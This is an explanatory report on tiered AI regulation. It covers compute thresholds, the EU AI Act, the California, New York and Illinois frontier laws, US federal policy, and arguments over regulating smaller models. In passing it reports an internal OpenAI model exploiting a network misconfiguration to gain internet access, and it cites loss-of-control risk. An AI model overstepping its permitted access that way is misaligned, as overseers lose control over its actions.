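# Tiered AI Regulation: Capability Thresholds and Whether Existing Safety Standards Suffice Below Them

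## What tiered regulation is and what the question asks

Tiered regulation of artificial intelligence sorts AI models into tiers and attaches a different set of legal duties to each. Most such laws and proposals use a single threshold. Developers of models above it must typically test for serious dangers, report to a regulator and protect the model from theft. Developers of models below it, called below-threshold models, have lighter duties or none. The question is whether regulators can govern below-threshold models with existing safety standards, plus a check before release that the model and its developer meet them, and how a regulator would know that they do.

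Most of the models at issue are general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The same model may power a homework helper and a tool for screening job applicants, so a regulator cannot judge it only by what one product is for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for a separate top tier for frontier models. These are roughly the most capable models of their time, though each law has its own definition. The paper warned that dangerous abilities can appear in these models unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that copies spread fast. It called for safety standards, reporting that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. It said less about AI outside the top tier. It allowed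 that versions of the same standards could apply to other models, but said frontier models would probably need stricter ones than most AI.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which precautions apply to which systems. Before spending money on a model, a developer can then find out which precautions it will have to take, provided it can tell early enough which tier the model will fall into. The need to predict a model's tier early strongly influences how lawmakers choose thresholds.

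### What a threshold measures

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity under more scrutiny. Other fields have long used such rules. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties, while US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. AI thresholds usually try both to spare small firms a burden, as the revenue rule does, and to concentrate supervision where a failure would do the most harm, as the bank rule does.

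Most AI tiers are based on company size, tested capability or training compute. Company size means revenue, spending or headcount. A regulator can find it in a firm's accounts, but it is a poor guide to any particular model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some leading AI developers have few employees, and that a threshold based on company size can cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

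Tested capability is what a model turns out to be able to do in a capability evaluation, such as a test of whether it can find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), regulators more commonly use compute, revenue and spending. Capability thresholds are more at home in the policies that developers write for themselves. (The number of users is a further candidate, but nobody can count users before release, so it cannot trigger a check that has to come first.)

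Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and compute is used as a proxy for capability because the two tend to rise together. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how accurately it predicts data, and more accurate prediction has generally brought broader ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add practical advantages. Compute is cheap to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning confidential details about the model. And because compute is expensive, a compute threshold mostly leaves universities and small firms alone.

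Capability evaluations measure a model's abilities more directly, but they are much harder to use as a first test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main types. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, while in red-teaming, people attack the model to find its weaknesses. Neither has a standard method, so two competent testers can reach different answers about the same model. Both need a finished or nearly finished model. A test can show that a model has some ability, but showing that it lacks one is far harder.

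Heim and Koessler accept that capability is a better guide to risk than compute. They propose using compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then using capability evaluations to help decide what the developers of those models must do. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic about compute thresholds, and conclude that if lawmakers use them at all, they may work best as an initial filter.

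### Estimating training compute

Compute in this sense is a total and not a speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled, with the chip's operations per second as the car's speed. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For most language models the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words, counting repeats if the developer runs through the same text more than once).

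The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations, or four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P in place of N, for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

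Take a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. It will serve as the running example.

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A second way to calculate the same quantity is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. In one worked example, the Commission assumes a chip that can do 300 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. On those assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 11.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for seven weeks. This is an industrial project, well beyond a hobbyist or a typical university department, even though the model is below the best-known legal threshold.

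That line is the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The example reaches 63% of it. The Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error, but even at the top of that margin the figure would be about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. The model is also far above 10²³ FLOP, the level from which the Commission will generally treat a language model as general-purpose, so calling it "below the threshold" is ambiguous unless the threshold is named.

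Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data into one number. The Commission lists a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and another with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on far more text. The Commission considers the combined measure an advantage because one threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data. The 70-billion-parameter example would therefore cross 10²⁵ FLOP with no increase in size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

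### What counts as an existing safety standard

The phrase "existing safety standards" covers three bodies of rules, which bind people in quite different ways.

General law is the oldest of them. It includes product safety law, liability (the rules under which an injured person can sue) and sector rules such as those for medical devices or lending. These apply whatever technology a product uses, and mostly regardless of how much compute went into it. However, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge might treat a model's training compute as one sign of whether its developer should have foreseen a harm. Unlike a pre-release check, liability applies after someone has been hurt, and it prevents harm only so far as the prospect of a lawsuit makes developers careful.

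Technical and management standards are documents that recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish after experts reach consensus. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe to illustrate two approaches to product standards. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test it, but leaves the choice of material to the maker. A design standard prescribes copper of a given thickness. Management standards apply to the organisation rather than its products. ISO 27001, for example, covers how a company manages information security, and a company can be certified without anyone having tested a particular product. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

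The newest group is codes of practice and safety frameworks. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign, sometimes with official backing, as with the EU's code for general-purpose models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. A developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, unless a law restricts this.

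### How strict a check can be

A compliance check determines, before release, whether a model and its developer meet the standards for their tier. It is a form of what other industries call conformity assessment, which Carnahan and Phelps divide into stages. First, someone gathers evidence by testing the product, inspecting it or auditing the maker's records. Next, someone reviews the evidence to decide whether the product meets the requirements. If it does, someone then issues a formal statement saying so. Some of this work may be repeated later to check that the statement is still true, which is called surveillance.

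Checks differ in strictness mainly according to who makes the decision and signs the statement.

In the mildest form, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would run the tests that the standard requires, keep the results on file and declare that the model complies. The developer may rely on an outside laboratory's tests but is still responsible for the declaration. Carnahan and Phelps write that industries generally use this form when the consequences of non-compliance are minor, when suitable penalties exist for selling products that fail, or when there is a working way to get such products off the market.

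In an outside assessment, an independent evaluator makes the decision. The evaluator tests the model or audits its developer, and has no stake in the result. US rules for children's products require this kind of independent testing. The evaluator may also need accreditation, a formal finding by another body that it is competent.

The strictest form is official approval, which makes it unlawful to release a model until a public authority agrees. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. They also describe a milder arrangement in which a supervisory authority identifies and punishes violations but does not have to approve each model.

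Under EU law, a developer that follows a recognised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. It does not have to argue from first principles that its precautions are good enough. The European Ombudsman traces this arrangement to 1985, when EU legislation began to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. For AI, a harmonised standard gains this legal force once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.

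However, Article 40 of the AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The European Commission reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, so following a code of practice does not confer it. The Commission does call adherence to an approved code a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, and it promises signatories fewer questions.

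### What would have to be true

No check removes all risk, and regulators do not normally expect one to. The world trade rules that Carnahan and Phelps quote ask for procedures no stricter than necessary to give "adequate confidence" that a product complies, taking account of the risks if it does not. For below-threshold models, existing standards and a check would meet that test only if four things hold at once:

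1. The threshold sorts models correctly, so that the models able to do the gravest harm end up above it. For compute, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) splits this into three assumptions: that someone can reliably measure or report the compute, that the line separates higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones, and that it will go on doing so as the field advances.
2. The standards cover the hazards of the models below the threshold. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord and omits the heating element will not achieve it, however faithfully the maker complies.
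3. The check detects non-compliance. Whoever carries it out needs enough access, skill and independence to tell a model that meets the standard from one that only appears to.
4. A pass stays valid after release. A kettle leaves the factory more or less finished. A model's developer may update it, and its users may connect it to new tools. If it is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, strangers may retrain it, and the model in use may no longer be the one that passed.

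Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another, since a rigorous check against a standard that omits the hazard will still pass a dangerous model. How much confidence is adequate depends on how much harm a below-threshold model could do, which is disputed. The report next covers current law and the main positions, then the evidence on the four conditions in the order listed, with the dispute over harm between the first and second.

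## What current rules require above and below their thresholds

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier AI laws impose no requirements on its developer. In the European Union the same model is in the top tier, so its developer must test it for systemic risks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

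*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments on frontier AI. It finds that they largely agree that developers in the top tier should assess their models' risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework, but disagree about which models belong in that tier. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, since many developers no longer disclose their compute, but based on them the EU's top tier appears to be several times the size of the American one.

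### The European Union

The lower of the AI Act's two compute figures, 10²³ FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines also include the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

Article 53 sets the duties for every general-purpose model. The developer must:

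- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer that releases its model's parameters under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. None of the listed duties requires a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

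Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, Article 55 adds four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. CSIS points out that the Act defines these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

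Duties can be uncertain even in the top tier. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty depends on one disputed definition. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

A developer whose model was trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP has only the Article 53 duties, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which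 counts towards designation. The Commission's power to designate models makes a model's tier harder to predict, but it allows the Commission to move a dangerous model into the top tier without new legislation, even if the model is below the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 53 as well as Article 55, so the lighter duties that apply below 10²⁵ FLOP are also enforceable. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No developer needs the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, whatever its size.

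The Act does require some products to be checked before release, regardless of compute. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit and grading exams, along with AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Whoever puts such a system on the market must first manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center describes the EU regime as relying on the manufacturer's own declaration. This is broadly right for uses such as hiring, but an outside body must assess many medical devices and some other products.

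These high-risk duties could matter a great deal for models below the threshold. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would not have to carry out a conformity assessment of the model, but a company that turned it into a hiring tool would have to assess the tool. The duties are not yet in force, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

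A company that modifies someone else's model can also become its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than most companies use to adapt a model, so most companies that build on it would not take on the Article 53 duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

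The three state laws have the same basic structure. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers of frontier models with less revenue have only the lighter set of duties. The laws don't cover companies that train only smaller models, whatever their revenue.

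The lighter duties in the California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), are modest. A frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It need not include test results. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

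Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do about it and how they protect unreleased models. Their release reports must summarise the risk assessments, the results and any role outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes harms such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting a million applicants.

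None of the three laws sets a safety level that a model must reach. A large developer chooses its own limits and is accountable for keeping to them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to verify what they say. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Both arguments are about frontier models and do not establish that the public needs less information about other models.

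The differences between the states lie mostly in timing and supervision:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026, with some provisions a year later | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, for large frontier developers |
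| Registration of large frontier developers | No | Every two years | Every year |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought it close to California's law. The text published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model and published nothing would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under this clause.

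Illinois has the strictest requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an annual audit by an outside firm with experience in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The audit covers whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and developers can release models without waiting for it.

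None of these duties apply below 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois "encourage" frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but do not require it. Other laws still apply. New York's act states that its duties are in addition to any others, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the official digest of SB 53, describes an existing California duty to publish documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system. That duty has no compute threshold, so it would cover the 70-billion-parameter model if its developer offered it to Californians. It concerns where the data came from and does not require safety testing.

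In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but it cannot make them itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If a dangerous model appears below the threshold, the European Commission can designate it, while California would have to pass another law.

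### State proposals with a wider reach

American legislators have tried to cover smaller or cheaper models in several bills, so far with little success. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. It would also have covered versions of them fine-tuned with at least 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of at least $10 million. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the clause because it named only one technique, and developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.

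A bill still pending in Michigan, H.B. 4668, sets its thresholds by spending instead of compute. It would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. The 70-billion-parameter model, which needs about 11.7 million chip-hours, would cost more than $5 million at any price above 43 cents per chip-hour, and such chips normally rent for more. If its developer also met the $100 million threshold, the bill would put the model in its top tier and require an outside audit, even though the model used only 6% of the compute that triggers the three state laws. CSIS considers the bill far from final approval and thinks its coverage of cheaper models may not survive.

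On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed going beyond SB 53 with baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory outside oversight, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the baseline standards applied below 10²⁶ operations, California would for the first time specify how safe smaller general-purpose models must be.

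### US federal policy

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly creates no licensing requirement. CSIS traces the policy change to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, then settled for a voluntary one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

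Events that summer made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that, in CSIS's account, barred everyone except US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description fits in one important respect, since the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a law specifying when it may do so.

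The government has not published the federal threshold, so nobody outside the process can say what a developer just below it must do. The government reportedly finalised the testing framework in August and excluded open-weight models. Conner lists which models the framework covers among the questions still open in October. The 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be covered, because concern about the most capable systems prompted the order, but without a published text its developer cannot check the model's tier before training begins.

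The main frontier bill in Congress would replace some of this with published rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, sets out its three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours. There is no minimum revenue.
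- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a licensed outside organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies would qualify.

The lowest tier closes a gap in an earlier draft, whose thresholds depended on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without owing any duties. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that shutdown provisions had lost support since SB 1047. They have since returned as a government power in both this bill and Newsom's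 proposal.

The FRONTIER Act would have very little effect on models below 10²⁶ operations. It would override the three state frontier laws, but only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general law, their rules for companies that deploy AI and their protections for children, which already provide most of the regulation of smaller models. The commentary also recommends that the sponsors reverse the provision for adjusting the compute threshold, so that officials could lower it instead of raising it. As drafted, the bill could cover fewer models over time, even if smaller ones became more dangerous.

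### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, and its enforcement decree sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, similar to the American laws. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Below it, companies must still tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces. Systems for "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, hiring and lending, are subject to further requirements on risk management and human oversight, regardless of compute.

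China's main rules depend on whether a company offers a model to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* of 2023 apply to services for the public in mainland China, exempt companies that only use a model internally, and contain no compute threshold. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, most public chatbots need official clearance before launch. China therefore checks many models far below the American thresholds, although much of the assessment concerns unlawful or politically unacceptable content rather than whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

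### The example model under each regime

The 70-billion-parameter model's training compute, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about one-sixteenth of the American and South Korean thresholds. The table shows what each jurisdiction would require of the model's developer.

| Regime | Where the model falls | What the rules require | Check before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, model rules | Above 10²³ FLOP; at 63% of 10²⁵ | Documentation, information for companies building on it, copyright policy, training summary; only the last two if open-source | No |
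| EU, high-risk uses | Depends on the product | Conformity assessment by whoever sells the high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, often by the seller itself |
| California | At 6.3% of 10²⁶ | Nothing under SB 53; documentation of training data under a separate law | No |
| New York and Illinois | At 6.3% of 10²⁶ | Nothing under the frontier laws | No |
| US federal framework | Unknown, probably outside | Nothing mandatory in the order | Voluntary, for covered models |
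| FRONTIER Act (pending) | At 6.3% of 10²⁶ | Nothing | No |
| South Korea | At 6.3% of 10²⁶ | Notices and labels; more for high-impact uses | No general check |
| China | Covered if offered to the public | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion | Yes, by the authorities |

Most of these regimes would not check the model before release, and several would not check a far larger one either. In California, a large frontier developer must publish its risk assessments before or at release, but no official has to read them first. In New York and Illinois, such a developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not the model's safety.

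A compliance check for below-threshold models would therefore be a new kind of duty in most of these places. If US lawmakers added one without changing the rules above the threshold, the 70-billion-parameter model would have to pass a check before release, while a model with 16 times the compute would still need only a published report.

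## The case for leaving smaller models to existing law

People who oppose a new check for below-threshold models make four main arguments. The most serious risks come from a handful of developers, so regulators should concentrate on those developers. Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. Harm depends on how people use a model, and sector regulators already govern many of the uses. Anyone hurt by a carelessly released model can sue. People who accept these arguments still disagree about what to do at the frontier, and only some of them think existing law is good enough for smaller models.

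### Who would exempt smaller models

Some would rely on existing law for nearly every model, including very capable ones. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, opposed government approval of any AI model, in response to reports that the White House might copy the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for drugs. He would leave safety to the companies' own testing, backed by the threat of lawsuits. His main example is Anthropic, which restricted Mythos after its own tests and gave a small group of other companies access so that they could improve their defences, though no law required it to do any of this.

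The example supports testing before release at least as much as it supports leaving companies alone, since Anthropic learned of the danger by testing. Self-policing for smaller models depends on their developers running comparable tests, and Lyons offers no evidence that they do. He relies on companies' commercial and reputational incentives, but a little-known start-up has less reputation to lose.

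David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, also prefers lawsuits to approval. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the leading labs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks does accept some AI-specific rules. He called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors are truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview.

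Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes a similar default of governing AI applications through each sector's existing laws. He makes larger exceptions for frontier labs, where he supports security requirements, reporting of serious incidents and independent testing. One reason is that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet.

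Frontier developers themselves want strict duties for the largest companies and an exemption for everyone else. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The 70-billion-parameter model would fall outside this scheme whoever trained it, because it is below the compute threshold. Some far larger models would too. Under the European Commission's assumptions about chips, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 185 million chip-hours, which would cost $370 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could pay for that and still spend less than $1 billion in the year. California would at least require a release report from such a company, but Anthropic's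 proposal would impose no duties on it.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, follows the same approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft sets the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts five companies that would meet both this threshold and the framework's financial conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

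Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, and Cimino says it would also preserve state common law on liability. Much of the existing law that applies to smaller models would therefore survive. After critics objected to the wording on state law, Anthropic promised to rewrite it.

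OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a mandatory federal evaluation before release, "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems", and warns against unnecessary barriers for start-ups, researchers and developers who build on frontier models. It sets no numerical threshold, but OpenAI bases its proposal on the California, New York and Illinois laws, which suggests a line somewhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

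The two companies also differ on how much freedom states would keep. Anthropic would let Congress override state law only on the specific functions that a strong federal law takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing of covered models. A state could still regulate the developers that Congress had exempted. OpenAI would override state laws that seek to regulate "the same frontier safety risks". That phrase refers to risks, not models, so it might prevent a state from testing a smaller model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Neither federal nor state rules on those risks would then apply to the model.

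Both companies claim only that the extra duties belong at the frontier, not that existing standards are sufficient for the models they leave out. Both also recommend public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, which Anthropic says should work "wherever the capability originates". That wording suggests Anthropic thinks not all the danger comes from the developers its rules would cover.

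Lyons comes closest to saying that existing law is enough, but even he expects industry standards to emerge from future litigation. He therefore relies more on courts and companies to produce standards than on those that already exist. Lorica starts from sector law and does not try to prove that it covers every hazard.

### Why approval might be unnecessary

Anthropic's proposed duties concern biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It considers these harms severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term with frontier systems. If only a few companies can build such systems, a regulator gains much more from watching those companies than from watching everyone else. Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology, and assigning those experts to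 the 70-billion-parameter model would leave them less time for frontier models.

This argument may not hold for long. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, proposes a yearly review of who is covered, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, goes further and says that abilities that take enormous compute today, including those of Mythos, will take much less within 6, 12 or 18 months. Partly for that reason, he would regulate frontier labs as companies. On his timeline, an exemption that is safe when Congress passes it could become unsafe before the first annual review is finished.

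The argument that a model's risks depend on how it is used is more durable. Lyons, drawing on his colleague Bronwyn Howell, argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that can be measured, however complex, whereas a language model responds to a nearly unlimited range of inputs in uses its developer may never have imagined. Even developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), so Lyons doubts that a government could certify a model as safe and thinks a certificate would give at most a false sense of security.

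A sector regulator has an easier task. If a bank uses the 70-billion-parameter model to assess loans, the regulator can ask how often it wrongly rejects applicants and whether the errors fall on one group more than another. If a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes, the regulator can ask whether it leaves out allergies. No single check before release could cover both questions and most of the others that will come up.

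This is a good reason to regulate how models are used in ordinary products, but a weaker reason to do nothing about the models themselves. Nobody can certify that a model will never make a mistake, but a tester can find out whether it has a particular dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The argument also assumes that the model is used by a business with a sector regulator, which is not the case when a criminal downloads an open-weight model to help write malicious software.

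### How a lawsuit can enforce a voluntary standard

Liability is supposed to deal with what sector rules miss. In a US negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. No statute spells out what reasonable care means for a model with 70 billion parameters, but a voluntary standard can help define it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can acquire legal weight in this way.

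Suppose a published guide recommends testing for a known method of extracting private data from a model. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model skips the test, and an attacker uses that method. The victims sue and offer the guide as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and the developer has to explain why it skipped the test. If the court finds it negligent, other developers have a reason to run the test, even though no agency has ordered them to.

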